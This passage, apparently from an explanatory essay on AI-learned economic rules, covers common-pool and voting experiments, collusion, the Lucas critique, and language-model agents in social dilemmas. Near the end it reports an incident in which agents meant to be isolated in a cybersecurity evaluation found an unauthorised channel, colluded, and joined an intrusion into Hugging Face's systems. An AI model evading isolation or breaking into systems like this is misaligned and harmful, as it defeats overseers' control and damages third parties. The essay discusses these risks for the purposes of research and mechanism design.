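If two players raid the pool at the same time and the other two return 80 per cent, the pool falls from 200 units to 112 and takes several rounds to recover. Each raider averages about 9 units a round, less than the 10 she would keep by cooperating. But if the raiders collude by taking turns, each returning 80 per cent while the other raids, they average 14.3 units each and the other two players average 11.

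Players in the common-pool experiments couldn't talk, but groups that meet repeatedly may learn to collude without talking. Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulated bidders in repeated auctions who colluded more often when winners paid their own bid than when winners paid the second-highest bid. When winners paid their own bid, telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the auctions more competitive.

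The information a rule gives players therefore affects how easily they can collude. In the common-pool game, seeing everyone's returns helps the group spot a raider, but it also lets two raiders check that each is keeping to their agreement.

### Players who know they are training the designer

Tacchetti and colleagues point out that participants may also try to influence a rule while it is still learning, if they know their behaviour will train it. A head player, for example, could stop contributing after the slightest cut in her payout. The virtual players would learn to do the same, and the designer would then learn to treat rich players gently. One person among the roughly 4,000 in the pilot data for HCRM could have little effect this way. The greater danger is that many people push the rule in the same direction, because their distortions would not cancel out.

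People change their behaviour when they think they are teaching a machine. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to Arts & Sciences at Washington University in St. Louis. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained it.

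A designer who learned from such people would overestimate how strongly others object to unfair shares. But the participants may not have been acting strategically. In WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that the researchers did not ask about motives and the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Tacchetti and colleagues say this problem has no direct parallel in applications such as language models. That claim seems too strong, since the people in these studies thought they were teaching an AI to play an ordinary game, not to set the game's rules. In the voting study, players did not know that either referee was a machine, so they had little reason to try to train it. A tax authority could hardly hide from taxpayers that it was learning from their behaviour.

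### Behaviour that changes with the rule

Even people with no wish to manipulate a rule respond to it. This is the basis of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) explains that people's habits are partly responses to the policy in force, so a policymaker cannot measure them once and rely on the result.

People playing under the proportional rule may return much of what they are offered because their next offer depends on it. Equal sharing removes that reason, and when people played under it, the pool nearly always ran out. A designer who saw players return 75 per cent of their offers under the proportional rule, and treated this as a habit, would wrongly predict that equal sharing would also keep the pool full, since 71 per cent is enough.

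*The AI Economist* claims to escape the critique because its simulated workers adapt whenever the tax changes. They do, but the forecast now depends on real workers having the same goals and learning in the same way. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* claims only that language models are less vulnerable to the critique, because they can reason about a changed environment. But most of the small models that Bin Tareaf tested did not adjust properly when he changed the payoffs.

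The virtual players in the studies by Koster and colleagues fall in between. They react to what the rule offers them and learned from games under many rules, but they have no goals they could use to work out a response to something new.

HCMD-zero and the common-pool study both collect data in repeated cycles, which partly addresses the critique. If both the rule and people's behaviour eventually stop changing, the latest data show how people behave under the rule the designer intends to use.

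But each cycle recruited new people, who had never seen the rule before and left within the hour. The records therefore show how beginners respond to each version, not how the same people would respond after a year. Experiment 4 comes closest to testing this, with three games that averaged 27.5 rounds each. The learned rule did better as players gained experience, which is encouraging, but they played only about 80 rounds in one sitting.

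Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call the general problem a "train-test-deploy gap". A system learns from the past, but people, organisations and other programs then adapt to it, so what it learned becomes unreliable. They argue that the harder a system exploits old patterns of behaviour, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete. They think better prediction won't solve this because people also react to being predicted.

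This is a serious warning for a designer whose rule relies on people's mistakes or habits. It applies less to a rule that gives people a good reason to cooperate. Under libertarian sharing, for instance, players contribute more as they learn about the rule. The risk depends on whether people who understand a rule better find a loophole or a reason to cooperate, and Experiment 4 suggests that players of the learned rule mostly found a reason to cooperate.

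People can also behave differently when they know a machine is in charge. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe it favours analytical traits. People who knew that an AI had set a sharing rule might similarly adjust their play to what they think the AI rewards.

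### Four strangers and a few pounds

The human experiments were narrow in several ways. Koster and colleagues varied few of these conditions, so there is little direct evidence of which way each might bias the results.

The interpolating rule would probably work less well in larger groups. In the same game with 100 players and a pool of 5,000 units, a full pool would still provide 50 units each. If 99 players returned 75 per cent of their offers, the pool would refill completely even if the hundredth returned nothing. She could keep 50 units every round and the rule would never exclude her, because it cuts off free riders only when the pool falls. Up to four players could do this at once. In a group of four, a single player who kept everything would reduce the pool to 157.5 units and lose nearly all of her next offer. The learned network might do better in a large group, since it also has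 a memory, but the experiments did not test this.

Each unit was worth £0.008, so exploiting a full pool earned a player at most 40p. With so little money at stake, players could afford to be generous and had little reason to search for loopholes, so the results probably look better than they would with large sums. But higher stakes could also encourage cooperation, because a fisher whose living depends on the stock has far more reason to preserve it than someone playing for a small bonus.

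Short games make the learned rule harder to exploit because players have little time to find a weakness, but they also leave players little time to learn how the rule rewards them, which counts against it.

The ban on communication probably exaggerates the learned rule's lead. Equal sharing might have done much better if players could have made promises, as in the experiments Ostrom described. But talking would also have helped raiders agree to take turns.

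All the participants in the common-pool study came from the UK and the USA, and the team collected no demographic data. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear. Where Herrmann and colleagues saw people punish high contributors, a rule that rewards them might cause more resentment. But it might also work better there than peer punishment, because players can't use it against each other.

Leaving out the games with drop-outs could make a rule look better than it is. Drop-outs caused by faulty internet connections would do little harm to the comparison, but a player who quits because the manager has offered her nothing for five rounds is evidence against the rule. Suppose 50 groups play, 30 sustain the pool, and ten of the 20 failing groups lose a frustrated member. Leaving out those ten raises the success rate from 60 to 75 per cent. Koster and colleagues give one drop-out figure for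 all the games, so it isn't clear whether some rules drove away more people than others.

### When programs play for people

People under a rule might also let AI agents make their decisions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models released in 2024 and 2025 on four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it also takes $2 from the other, so each wants to undercut the other by a dollar.

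The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. They then added one of four arrangements:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but see how each new partner behaved before. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's past partners.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
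- Contracts: players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove a dilemma completely. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points, each player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

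The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after 1,000 simulated steps in which the more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
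| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the models defected when there was no repetition, mediation or contract, and competition between them made outcomes slightly worse. When one of these arrangements was in place, competition favoured the models that were able to cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these arrangements, provided that reputation uses the fuller record and the chance of further rounds is high enough. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The measured payoffs ranged from 0.23 to 0.80, so a designer can't infer from the proof how much cooperation to expect.

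These results cover selfish models that proposed and voted on their own mediators and contracts. The experiments included no people and did not test a learned rule. The results suggest that reciprocity, which matters so much among people, may be a weak basis for a rule that governs agents, because under reputation the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

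A rule fitted to people could therefore fail with agents that play for them. Under liberal egalitarian sharing with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, human head players kept contributing, although their incentive was to give nothing. An agent told to maximise a head player's coins would give nothing, and each tail player would end with 6.4 coins instead of 8.8. HCRM's threshold doesn't remove this incentive. A rule trained on rational players might suit such agents better, although people voted against it.

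Groups that mix people and agents could be harder still for a learned rule. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people became more selfish with computerised players and tried to exploit them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that, in all five of its games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when an AI decided for their partner. Mutzner and colleagues found no such effect in their public goods game, but a designer still can't assume that reciprocators will treat an agent like the person it represents.

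### Agents that can be copied

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that rules made for people often rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent. Copying would let a player exploit some of the rules in the voting study. If players with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins all contribute everything, liberal egalitarian sharing gives each of them 8.8 coins. If the head player instead enters as two agents with 5 coins each, the rule divides the same fund equally among five players. Each gets 7.04 coins, so the head player collects 14.08. Libertarian sharing would pay her 16 coins whether she entered as one agent or two.

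Copies also make the same mistakes at the same time. One raider could profit from the interpolating rule, but if all four players used the same raiding program, each copy would keep its 50 units in the first round and the pool would be permanently empty.

Collusion may also be hard to prevent, and designers can't rule it out just by not giving agents a chat channel. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

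Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions that govern agents: reciprocal contributions, accountable authority, separation of functions, independent judgment, criticism and correction, human direction, and regular revision of the rules. He would also hold the people or organisations that operate the agents responsible. This would stop the head player from counting twice, but only if somebody could verify who runs each agent.

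The principles come from studies of human institutions, and Törnberg says nobody can assume they will work for agents. He proposes placing matched populations of agents under different rules, but reports no results. His example is MoltJournal, a journal he designed and runs for AI research agents. Operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. He warns that such credits could encourage superficial reviews and collusion.

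AI agents would make testing easier because a designer could train and test a rule on the agents themselves, instead of on imitations of them, and repeat the test thousands of times. But an operator can switch to a new model overnight, and the Lucas critique would then apply to the whole population at once.

### Trials in the field

All the human tests of learned rules described here took place in online games that researchers had built. Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the research was still largely at a "proof-of-concept" stage, and that its practitioners did not consider the rules ready for real use. Hand-designed mechanisms are much further along in practical use. Economists have applied similar principles to systems that match organ donors with patients and applicants with schools.

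Koster and colleagues suggest starting in settings where data already exist and experiments are safe, such as auctions, queues in an amusement park, or rewards for contributing to an online community. An online community could introduce a learned rule in randomly chosen groups and keep its existing rule in the others. The trial would need to run for months, let members talk to each other, and count everyone who left. The organisers could also pay members to report loopholes, and keep the old rule ready in case the new one failed.
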